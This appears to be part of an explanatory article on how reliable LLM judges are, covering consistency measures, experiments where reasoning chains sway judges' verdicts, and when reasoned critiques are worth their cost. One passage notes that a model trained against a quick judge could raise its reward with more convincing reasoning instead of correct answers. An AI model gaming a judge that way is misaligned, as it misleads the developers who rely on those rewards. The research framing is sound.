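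Explaining a verdict can make a judge less consistent, possibly because the judge has to find some difference between two answers of nearly equal quality and may find a different one when their order changes. Another experiment supports this idea. Feng and colleagues had a judge write one rubric per question and apply it to every pair of answers, so that its criteria could not shift between comparisons. IPI fell by 16.1% and TOV by 11.0%.

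Neither measure can show that a judge is right. A judge that always prefers the longer answer would score zero on both, and so would one that ranked all six answers in the reverse of the correct order. If the correct verdicts form a consistent ranking, TOV does give a minimum number of errors, so a judge with a TOV of 4 must have made at least four. But a judge with a TOV of zero could have made any number of errors up to 30.

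Across the 13 judges, both measures correlated with the error rate on 599 labeled questions, with rank correlations of 0.89 for IPI and 0.88 for TOV. SAGE is therefore useful for a first comparison of judges, but it is weaker evidence about a change to a single judge. DeepSeek-V3 became more consistent without explanations, but it could have done so by judging better or by relying on a simple cue such as length.

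### When the answer comes with its own reasoning

A judge may also have to read reasoning that it didn't write. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) gave judges either an answer alone or the answer with the reasoning that led to it. The judges wrote no reasoning themselves. They replied "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, so a judge that rejected an answer may only have been unsure about it.

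The clearest results come from 500 questions in Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions. Qwen3-8B wrote the answers, and only 23.2% of them were right. Tu and colleagues report mistakes as shares of all answers. Dividing by the share of wrong or right answers gives the following rates, in percent:

| Judge | False acceptances, answer only | False acceptances, with reasoning | Correct answers rejected, answer only | Correct answers rejected, with reasoning |
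|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 86 | 16 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58 | 74 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 30 | 29 | 11 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45 | 23 | 9 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 | 8 | 9 | 44 |

The weaker judges were more likely to accept an answer when they saw the reasoning behind it. In one example, the question was who the girl is in the video for Green Day's song "21 Guns". Qwen3-8B assigned the song to the wrong album, identified the girl as a fan called Amanda Kessel, and gave a coherent story about her. The correct answer is Lisa Stelly, but weak judges accepted Kessel after reading the story.

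The stronger judges became more likely to reject answers, so they caught more errors but also rejected more correct answers. Claude rejected 44% of the correct answers, but its overall accuracy still rose from 75.8% to 84.0% because most of the answers were wrong. If most had been correct, the same behaviour would have lowered its accuracy.

This advantage disappeared when the reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1, a more capable model than Qwen3-8B. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 46.4% of the questions correctly. Seeing its reasoning raised the strong judges' false acceptance rates, from 17% to 87% for GPT-4o and from 12% to 63% for Claude. GPT-4o's verdicts were right 88.0% of the time when it saw only the answers, but 51.6% of the time when it also saw the reasoning.

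Showing judges the reasoning didn't reliably help in mathematics either. On a set of 70 correct and 70 wrong answers to MATH500 problems, five of six judges became less accurate when they saw Qwen3-8B's reasoning. Qwen3-14B's accuracy dropped from 80.0% to 56.4% and GPT-4o's from 95.7% to 90.0%. Only Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest judges, improved, from 52.9% to 63.6%.

To find out what the judges were responding to, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant sentences at the start of the reasoning, such as "the Earth orbits the Sun every 365 days". The answers stayed the same, and 44.8% of them were correct. Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate fell from 91.0% to 61.0%, GPT-4o's from 48.6% to 18.4%, and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 24.4% to 1.0%. DeepSeek must therefore have rejected almost every correct answer. The same sentences lowered acceptance less when they came at the end of the reasoning.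 Compared with the true sentences, four false ones led most judges to accept even fewer answers, but GPT-4o accepted slightly more. Smooth writing evidently influenced these verdicts strongly, whether or not the answer was right.

The experiment doesn't show how a critic that checks each step would respond to the same reasoning. Such a critic has to see the steps, but labeling each one might make it harder to mislead. A model trained against a judge that gives quick verdicts could increase its reward by writing more convincing reasoning without getting more answers right. Judges have even accepted answers with no content, which is a problem when their verdicts serve as rewards.

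### When to pay for a critique

A critique is worth its cost if it changes enough verdicts for the better:

(share of verdicts corrected − share spoiled) × value of a correct verdict > extra cost of the reasoning

How much reasoning helps Qwen3-4B depends heavily on the task. To gain one additional correct verdict, the model has to reason through about five pairs on Chat Hard, about seven on the reasoning questions, 29 on safety, and about 120 on ordinary chat. For safety, a written rubric is the better first choice, since it improved accuracy more and used less compute.

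When a judge handles a mixture of tasks, a program called a router can decide which ones need reasoning. If a reasoned verdict uses five times as much compute as a quick one, a developer with enough compute for an average of three quick verdicts per item can use reasoning on half the items, and the router should pick the half that most need it.

Zhang and colleagues trained a small neural network, called a router, to decide from the prompt and the two responses whether the judge should reason before its verdict. The router learned from 40,000 labelled pairs that the judge had assessed both with and without reasoning. To prepare it for unfamiliar questions, the training weighted pairs with a wrong verdict about 2.7 times as heavily as pairs with a right one. On data similar to its training set, the router matched the accuracy of constant reasoning at about half the cost. On three other benchmarks,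 the version for Qwen3-8B averaged 90.0%, about a point above the best of three existing routers.

A router's main benefit is lower cost. By Jayarao and colleagues' counts, a perfect router would have scored 83% on Chat Hard, compared with 79% for reasoning every time. Zhang and colleagues also found that choosing between the modes helped larger judges less, because they were already more accurate without reasoning. Their largest judge had only 8 billion parameters, so a developer using a frontier model should measure the difference again on a few hundred labelled items.

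Asking the judge whether it needs to reason is not a good substitute. When Zhang and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-4B, it reasoned about nearly everything.
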